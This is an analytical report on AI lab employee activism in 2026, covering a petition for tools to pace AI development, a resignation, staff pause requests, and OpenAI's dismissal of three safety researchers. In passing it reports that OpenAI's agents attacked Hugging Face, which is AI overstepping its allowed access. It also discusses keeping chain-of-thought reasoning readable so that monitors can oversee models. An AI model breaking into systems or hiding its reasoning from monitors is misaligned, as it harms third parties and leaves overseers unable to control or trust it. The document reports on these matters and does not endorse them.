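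## The July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of rival labs published a joint statement about the speed of AI development, which the year's earlier staff campaigns had not addressed. The signers did not ask any lab to slow down, and they included several of the executives who would have to order a slowdown. The petition is good evidence that many people at the labs worry about the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence that they would oppose their employers over it.

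### What the signers wrote

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. The signers begin by writing that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there is a real risk of capabilities then growing faster than anyone can understand or control.

They worry about a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. Researchers already use AI models to write code and run experiments. If models come to do most of this work, each generation could help build the next one sooner. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining of Claude's base models at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on his signature that models do more of this work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that he isn't sure where the acceleration will stop.

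The signers write in the second paragraph that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would rather both slow down than both race. Each does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows while the other races. So each lab races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. An agreement that both can check and enforce would solve the problem.

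The signers claim only that labs face pressure not to slow down alone, not that no lab can do it. OpenAI did so briefly that month when, according to Altman, the Hugging Face attack forced it to pause its own model training. A long pause would cost much more, and staff who own equity have a financial reason to prefer one that binds every lab.

Labs may also be unable to agree among themselves to slow down. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who both signed, mention antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. That would be a good reason to address the petition to a government.

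The signers' one request is that the US government back international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They present this as an extension of the government's existing work on monitoring new models. By the time of the petition, according to Nolan, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

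The signers do not describe the tools. A lab that agrees to slow down would need a way to check that its rivals had too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to research that found a model's internal computations can be reproduced exactly if its developer reports enough information. An inspector could presumably rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. Tim Fist, a policy analyst, would start with the government's ability to monitor AI development and with stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

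### How the press reported it

The signers asked for the ability to slow AI development later, and took no position on whether to slow it now. Some journalists missed this distinction. Gold began the CNN story *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and SmarterX's, *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, have the same problem, although Notebookcheck's reporter explained in the article that staff wanted tools to use if necessary.

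Other outlets were more careful. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* are accurate headlines. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explain that the signers were not calling for a pause.

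The signers disagree about whether to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes 70 personal comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continue.

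Other signers would go much further than the shared text. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but that appears to be true of only some of them.

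Mowshowitz thinks the drafters chose their words to make this breadth possible. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and they did not spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, criticized these choices. He wanted them to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but thinks many signers would have refused to sign a text with the word "stop". He is probably right, so a signature on the milder text is weak evidence of whether the signer would support stopping.

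### Who signed

The number of signatures grew quickly and then leveled off:

- 1,134 on the evening of 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)
- 1,224 the next day, according to Mowshowitz
- 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*
- 1,386 by the time Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, mentioned the petition in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in a later article

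About 82 percent of the 1,386 signatories had signed by the end of the first day. Staff had been passing the petition around before its release, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Only 62 people joined after the first week, either because most people willing to sign had already heard about it or because the organizers stopped recruiting once the press had covered it.

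The copy of the list from 28 July gives each signer's employer. The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated that evening what share of each company's staff had signed, using headcounts from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Share of company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% of Google DeepMind |
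| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Trask's percentages use slightly higher counts than the table. He searched the petition's page for each company's name, which may have picked up later signatures or mentions in comments, but the effect is small. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, was the only conspicuous absence.

About a quarter of the signers, 267 people, kept their names off the public list. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the signers' identities were verified.

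The organizers listed the most senior signers first, including Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the startup Thinking Machines; OpenAI's chief research officer; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signers can't be fully broken down by seniority because many gave no job title and the most common title, "Member of Technical Staff", covers people of very different rank. Joseph, who runs pretraining at Anthropic, is listed under that title. Recruiters, salespeople and a Meta content producer also signed.

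The petition's signatories included people who had been on different sides of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Pachocki had resigned over it, while Leike's name was missing from the leaked copy of the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, signed within days of the petition's release. All four OpenAI employees publicly named as donors to Guardrails Alliance also signed. Sofia Liguori of the DeepMind union drive signed despite her doubts about the attention given to "rogue" models.

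Support for the petition and for the February letter against military uses differed by company. Nearly 1,000 Google employees signed the letter, about five times as many as signed the petition on its first day. At OpenAI, more employees signed the petition (330) than the letter (just over 100). Opposing military contracts and wanting tools to slow AI development are evidently separate causes, though some people support both.

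### What share of lab staff signed

Wang guessed that the signers were 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. With 1,386 signers, this implies a total workforce of between

1,386 / 0.10 = 13,860 and 1,386 / 0.08 = 17,325.

Trask's headcounts are much higher. He found 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, a total of 26,259. About 7 percent of the first-day signers worked elsewhere. If that proportion held, roughly 1,290 of the 1,386 signers worked at these three companies, which is 4.9 percent of their staff.

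Neither figure is exact. LinkedIn can overstate a company's size, because contractors list it as their employer and former staff forget to update their profiles. But for Wang's guess to be correct, all the labs together would have to employ only 53 to 66 percent as many people as Trask counted at three of them. His Google headcount is also too low for this comparison, because it covers only DeepMind, while some signers worked in Google Cloud and other divisions. About 5 percent is therefore a better estimate than 8 to 10, unless Wang was thinking only of researchers and engineers. Her guess does fit Anthropic, where nearly 10 percent signed on the first day.

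The petition's 5 percent and the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed the letter of November 2023 measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that staff cared twenty times as much about Altman as about the pace of AI.

In November 2023 every OpenAI employee had a job at stake, and colleagues could see who had not signed. In July 2026 nothing happened to people who didn't sign. Many of them may not have read the petition, or may have agreed with it but never got around to signing. Others may not have trusted the US government with the task, or may have thought the idea harmful. Nobody knows how many of the 95 percent who didn't sign fall into each group.

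The number of signatures also served a different purpose in 2023, when a high share made the threat to leave effective. The 2026 signers made no such threat, and officials would pay attention to their petition mainly because of who had signed. The 5 percent figure understates the petition's strength in that respect. Mowshowitz remarks that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed than of staff in general.

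A survey of randomly chosen employees, with anonymous answers, would be far better evidence of majority opinion than either letter.

### Whether it put pressure on managers

Most of the first day's signers were agreeing with their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which employed 76 percent of them, both endorsed the petition publicly on the day of its release. Anthropic had written in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Employees at either company had little reason to fear that signing would displease management.

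Staff may still have persuaded their managers earlier, while the petition was being drafted. Mowshowitz quotes a social media post that credits Wang and two other OpenAI safety researchers with a central part in the petition. If they took the idea to executives and won their support, they had real influence without needing a confrontation. But one post is weak evidence, and the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", explains OpenAI's support at least as well.

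Google was less committed, saying only that it was developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society". But Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed the petition, and two weeks earlier its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

Meta is the only company where signing clearly put employees at odds with their chief executive. Huxiu reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote a post on the same day arguing that predictions of AI doom and centralized regulation were more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition. Some of the 62 Meta signers may have added their names before Zuckerberg's post, so they may not all have knowingly defied him. They are still the best evidence in the petition that staff will ask for caution when their chief executive disagrees, but they are a small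 group in a very large company.

The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. It was lower at OpenAI, which endorsed the petition, and lowest at Google, which did not endorse it and whose chief executive did not sign. Employees may sign more readily when their leaders approve, or Anthropic may hire people who are already worried and have worried leaders for the same reason. Three companies are too few to tell, but the first explanation is slightly favored by the fact that, in 2026, three times as many OpenAI staff signed this petition, which the company supported, as signed a letter against military terms it was about to accept.

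Even managers who disliked the petition had little to resist, because granting its request would not have delayed a model or cost a lab any revenue. The signers could have asked their employers to fund research on verification, or to publish the conditions under which they would stop training, but they did not. Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest when he wrote that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. But he wrote this in his personal comment, which did not commit the other signers.

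One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as the 2023 letter for Altman did, whereas this one was meant to change the policy of a government that does not want to give international bodies control over important technology. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* also calls the appeal to Washington a gesture that the signers must know is futile. Another of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

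The petition may matter more inside the labs than in Washington. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab can see that the others also want to slow down. The February letter's signers had reasoned the same way about the Pentagon, but OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within about a day. This time executives also declared their position, which gives rival labs a more useful signal, though they said only what they would like governments to make possible.

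### How alarmed the signers are

Mowshowitz considers the petition strong evidence that support for preventing an AI catastrophe is greater than people had thought. At a minimum, he wants readers to believe that many lab employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about humanity's choices, largely because of the petition. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding.

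They have a good case about the senior scientists, who know better than almost anyone how much AI research their own systems already do. By signing, these scientists publicly admitted that the technology they sell might get beyond anyone's control, which is awkward for a company's chief scientist.

Some signers sound terrified. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that trying to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely and wants safety mechanisms as a precaution. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes letting companies capture their regulators. Only 6 percent of signers left a comment, and they may not be typical of the rest.

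Huxiu reports that some academics and people in the industry suspect the leading labs want to change the rules because competitors are catching up. A coordinated slowdown could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. This motive is plausible for executives and shareholders, but less so for the many engineers who wrote about losing control of AI. Because both groups signed the same text, the signatures don't show how much of the support was commercially motivated.

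It is also hard to say whether alarm has grown. Huxiu notes that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, led by Elon Musk, came from outside the leading companies and that none of their core staff took part. By 2026 AI systems were much more capable, but the request was also much milder. Some of the chief scientists who signed in 2026 might have refused to sign a call for an immediate pause.

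### Staff petitions in favor of speed

There seems to be no public petition by lab employees for faster development or against "Pacing the Frontier". Some staff do sympathize with that side. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" but assured "accelerationist" followers of a commitment to fight any permanent pause.

The closest thing to a rival letter came out four days before the petition, and companies rather than employees signed it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. Twenty-five companies had signed the letter at its launch, according to Fortune (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it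 in his first post on X. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX.

Many of the signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei argues that increasingly capable open models are harder to control because their developers cannot revoke or update them after release. Willison notes, however, that Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban.

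OpenAI supported both letters, which is consistent as long as open models stay well behind the frontier. If they catch up, a slowdown that covered only closed models would not slow the frontier, and one that covered open models would need the kind of restriction that the corporate signatories oppose. Employees had no vote on the open-weight letter, so it is evidence only of what their companies want.

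The lack of a staff petition for speed is weak evidence that few employees favor speed. People rarely petition for what their employer is already doing, and in July 2026 the labs were already developing AI about as fast as they could. OpenAI's staff organized in 2023 only after the board had disrupted the company's plans. If a lab canceled its next model or stopped training for six months, employees who wanted to go faster would have a reason to organize too.

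## Resignation, organizing and dismissals, September to December 2026

The signers of the July petition asked nothing of the labs themselves. Six weeks later, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, some employees began asking their own executives to pause. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff who had argued for more caution. No one has reported an organized response from their colleagues.

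### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were earnest when he left on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the labs slowed down together.

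OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face contributed a good deal to Coxon's resignation. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine some of its records of the attack. METR's report came out in late August and shook Coxon, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He resigned within days. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of the three people the company dismissed a few weeks later.

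Coxon went further than the petition. He thought the attack had made agreements between American labs more likely, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their public statements and privately admit they are afraid.

His former colleagues confirmed this last point. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* quotes a group chat seen by The New York Times, in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." Another thought it was good that Coxon had made the group chat public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted the same day that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Julie Steele, one of the OpenAI donors to Guardrails Alliance, said AI companies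 needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all.

None of the three announced that they were leaving. They shared Coxon's estimate of the danger but evidently not his view of what to do about it, or not yet. His explanation was that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had grasped them but trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

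One researcher's departure does a large lab little harm, so most of Coxon's influence came from publicity. His posts on X drew more than 100 million views in the first few days, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties called for action, including a special session on AI.

### Staff ask executives to pause

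The Times based its story on accounts from a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. The Irish Times published a longer version, in which nine said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the labs were building AI too fast.

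This appears to be the first time lab employees asked their own employers to slow down, so it is better evidence of a wish for caution than the petition was. It is also much less well documented, since nobody has published the requests or said how many people made them. The requests may have come from groups or from individuals talking to executives they knew, and it is unclear whether staff wanted their own lab to stop alone or only alongside its rivals. The six sources did not describe any threat to resign or strike. The group involved may have been fairly small, since some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to.

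Altman told a staff meeting that week, in response, that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival labs. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognized safety standards. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote that the labs must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators wider access, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

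Staff had asked for a pause, but the executives offered only to join one if others did, a condition that would allow each company to keep going at full speed until its rivals agreed. People with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the labs feared antitrust trouble if they made such an agreement among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public within a year.

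Anthropic's spokesperson called for something even narrower, telling Ghaffary that the industry should find a lawful way to pace its releases of powerful models. A lab could delay a release for months while continuing to train the next model. OpenAI had recently gone further by slowing parts of its development and pausing some internal training over safety concerns.

Employees probably influenced when the executives made these statements more than what they said. The statements came within days of the staff's requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed the petition in July, and by the second week of September both were also facing Congress and an audience of millions.

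### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as a small, informal project. Its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

Mishkin offered the group as an alternative to quitting like Coxon. She wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use the leverage that staying gave them. She had a point, because a lab that loses its most worried employees has fewer people left to object.

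Holding a company to its commitments is a shrewd aim for employees, because management cannot easily call them disloyal for wanting it to keep its word. But staff can enforce only what the company has already promised. OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, and employees could check whether it did, but it had promised to slow down only if its rivals also slowed down.

Little else about the Coalition is public. The Times reporters name only one organizer, Mishkin, and neither they nor the blog Astral Codex Ten says how many members the Coalition has. The blog's author, who had been in contact with people organizing lab staff and supports them, wrote after the October dismissals that the Coalition was helping interested employees and looking into other ways to organize, possibly including union tactics.

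The Coalition does not seem to have made a public demand of any lab by early December. It may be doing useful work in private, since employees can get advice without telling their managers. But without a public demand, the group's existence is weak evidence about what most staff want.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety staff

The three people OpenAI dismissed on 1 October were closely involved in its safety work. Jasmine Wang had co-led its program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the petition's drafters adopted. Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

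All three had also argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning in steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can monitor a model by reading these steps, and OpenAI's staff used them to work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A design that let models do more of their reasoning internally might make them more capable but would leave much less to read. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on why labs should keep models' reasoning visible.

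In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Because it concerned which models a lab may build, it could have slowed OpenAI's technical progress somewhat, whereas most of the limits that Google's staff sought on military work would have reduced only revenue.

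On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked Wang, Korbak, Balesni and others to come to meetings, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Balesni's messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called Wang, Korbak and Balesni into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

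#### The researchers' account

The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being The Information's source, and point out that the article undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They answer the other allegations one at a time:

- Korbak's job was to communicate with METR, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he did it.
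- Balesni had removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because OpenAI had given it to her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which never happened. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

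They do not claim in the letter that OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety. Balesni did accuse the company on X of firing them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press (2026). He also called the official reasons pretextual. He sounded less certain after The Wall Street Journal published its account of the investigation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it had been only a badly run inquiry "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

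#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

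OpenAI later told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with METR. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say it has not told them in writing either.

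#### Which account is more believable

Many other OpenAI employees had spoken out, which counts in the company's favor, because a company that dismissed people simply for wanting caution could have dismissed hundreds. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI signers of the July petition, which the company endorsed. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in the week of Coxon's resignation and said publicly that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

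Korbak and Balesni worked unusually closely with outsiders. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from METR. Because their work depended on talking to people at other organizations, a strict rule about information would affect them much more than a researcher who never spoke to anyone outside. They may have broken a rule, as OpenAI says, and also have lost their jobs because of how they did their safety work.

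Wang's case is harder to fit into either account. She says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to the executive's email, but she describes opening it once, by accident. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself but did not say what it objected to. OpenAI could settle that part of the dispute by giving Wang the mail system's records, which would probably show how many messages she opened.

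Astral Codex Ten concludes that the accusations of leaking "now seem to be false". That is premature, because the public evidence consists mainly of denials by the three researchers and Greenblatt. Mowshowitz also distrusts OpenAI but is more careful, accepting that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details of such accusations private. He adds that OpenAI may have learned from dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, when telling him exactly what he had done wrong made the company look worse. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had refused to sign the letter for Altman. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

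#### What the three asked for

Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to tell employees clearly how they may work with external safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

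Auditing made some progress later that month. OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's. It also gave its own staff the kind of specific rule that would have helped OpenAI's researchers in August, telling them to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

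### The staff response compared with November 2023

Wang warned that more dismissals might follow "unless employees take a stand now", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. She and her co-authors ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence that Mira Murati and others had posted during the campaign for Altman.

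By early December there seems to have been no staff letter, petition or walkout over the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a continuing debate about them inside the company. But Mowshowitz noticed that nobody still at OpenAI was commenting publicly, and the OpenAI people he quotes by name as critics had already left. One of them, Mishkin, urged staff at every lab to think carefully about what they worked on, and added, half joking, that it was "a great time to pace" and take a long lunch.

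| | November 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost their job | The chief executive | Three safety staff |
| Main request | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Admit auditors, keep models monitorable and clarify the rules |
| Share of staff who joined | 97 percent | No known collective action |
| Cost of joining | Low, with a promise of jobs at Microsoft | Possibly dismissal |
| Management's stance | Nearly all executives signed | Management made the decision and defended it |
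| Result | Altman returned within five days | The dismissals stand |

Support from 97 percent of staff was unlikely this time, because OpenAI had grown from about 770 people to perhaps 10,000, and most of them had probably never met Wang, Korbak or Balesni. The 394 people who signed the July petition are a fairer benchmark. They had endorsed a text built around Wang's own term, and a letter signed by even a tenth of them would have had about 40 names. No letter appeared, and five differences between the two dismissals could explain why.

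**Rank.** Altman ran the company, and every employee's work and pay depended to some extent on him. Most senior managers were his allies and could spread a letter through their teams in a morning. The three researchers had admirers but no comparable network, and their own managers worked for the organization that had dismissed them.

In 2023, even employees who didn't particularly like Altman had a reason to sign the letter, because they feared that the company would collapse. In 2026, OpenAI could carry on without the three researchers. A large protest was the most likely way for the dismissals to seriously damage the company, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, so anyone worried about its future had a reason to keep quiet.

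Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, so no employee had to resign alone. Staff had no such offer in 2026. Skilled researchers could still find work elsewhere, but each would have had to arrange it separately and persuade others to leave at the same time. This explains why staff did not threaten to quit together, but not why they wrote no letter, which they could have done without any such threat.

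Employees could not tell whether their dismissed colleagues had broken the rules, and few people want to defend someone who may have leaked secrets. But OpenAI's staff did not have the facts when the board fired Altman in 2023 either, and the board's silence made them angrier. An unexplained dismissal is therefore not enough to start a revolt. It probably matters more whether senior people dispute the official reason, as OpenAI's executives did for Altman.

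Employees who feared Altman's revenge in 2023 had a reason to sign, but in 2026 fear of management was a reason not to. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because staff had been organizing in encrypted chats since the summer and now knew that investigators might ask to see their phones. Wang also worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the new auditors what is happening, which would make the auditors much less useful.

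Most of these differences involve management's opposition, which might have been enough by itself to prevent a public protest. OpenAI's staff also wrote no joint letter when the company disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. The two cases suggest that employees who worry about safety find it hard to organize against their own executives, however many of them there are.

They say much less about how many such employees there are. Suppose the lack of a protest in 2026 had a 95 percent chance of happening if most staff favored speed, and an 85 percent chance if most favored caution but saw the risks of speaking up. These figures are invented, but the second should be high for the reasons above. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability that most staff favored speed at

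0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

Some employees may also have stayed silent without opposing caution, either because they believed OpenAI's account or because the company had already agreed to everything in the letter.

A better test would hold rank and management's stance constant and vary only what the dismissed employees had wanted. The dismissal of three little-known OpenAI engineers who had pushed for faster releases would be such a test, but no such dismissal is known. If hundreds of colleagues signed a letter defending the engineers, the lack of protest in October 2026 would begin to look like a preference for speed. If nobody protested for them either, the lack of protest in October would be little evidence of staff views on safety.

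## How equity stakes affect what staff ask for

A slowdown would cost many lab employees money because they hold equity in their lab. A lab loses value if it stops improving its models while its rivals continue. Staff with equity should therefore resist a unilateral slowdown much more than a coordinated one, and most of what employees asked for in 2026 fits that prediction. But this is weak evidence that money influences their requests, because an employee with no shares could also prefer a coordinated slowdown if she worries about competitors.

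### What staff own and when they can sell

More is public about Anthropic's equity than OpenAI's, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its staff hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which become shares as they vest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes its figures from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October. On 30 June, the shares covered by all outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than the option holders would have paid for them. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of this.

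Anthropic's vested options average about $9.4 million for each of its 5,300 employees, but few people hold close to that amount. Founders and former staff own some of the options. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the current staff have been there for less than two years.

Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units. It would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense for these units if its public offering had closed on 30 June, which suggests that at least some of them could not fully vest until the company went public. Employees who held such units had a particular reason to want the offering to go ahead.

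Some staff could sell shares before Anthropic's public offering. In 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 selected shareholders, including employees, sold $4.66 billion of stock in a tender offer at $25.91 a share. Seven months later Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, so the shares staff had kept were worth more than three times the tender price on paper.

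Anthropic's employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first results as a public company, early in 2027. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, in which they set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually require such plans only for senior managers.

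On the first day, employees, former employees and certain other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their equity. They used to hold units that entitled them to a share of profits, but they have held ordinary stock since the company restructured in October 2025. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first equity to vest. Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers at the leading labs also get favorable vesting schedules.

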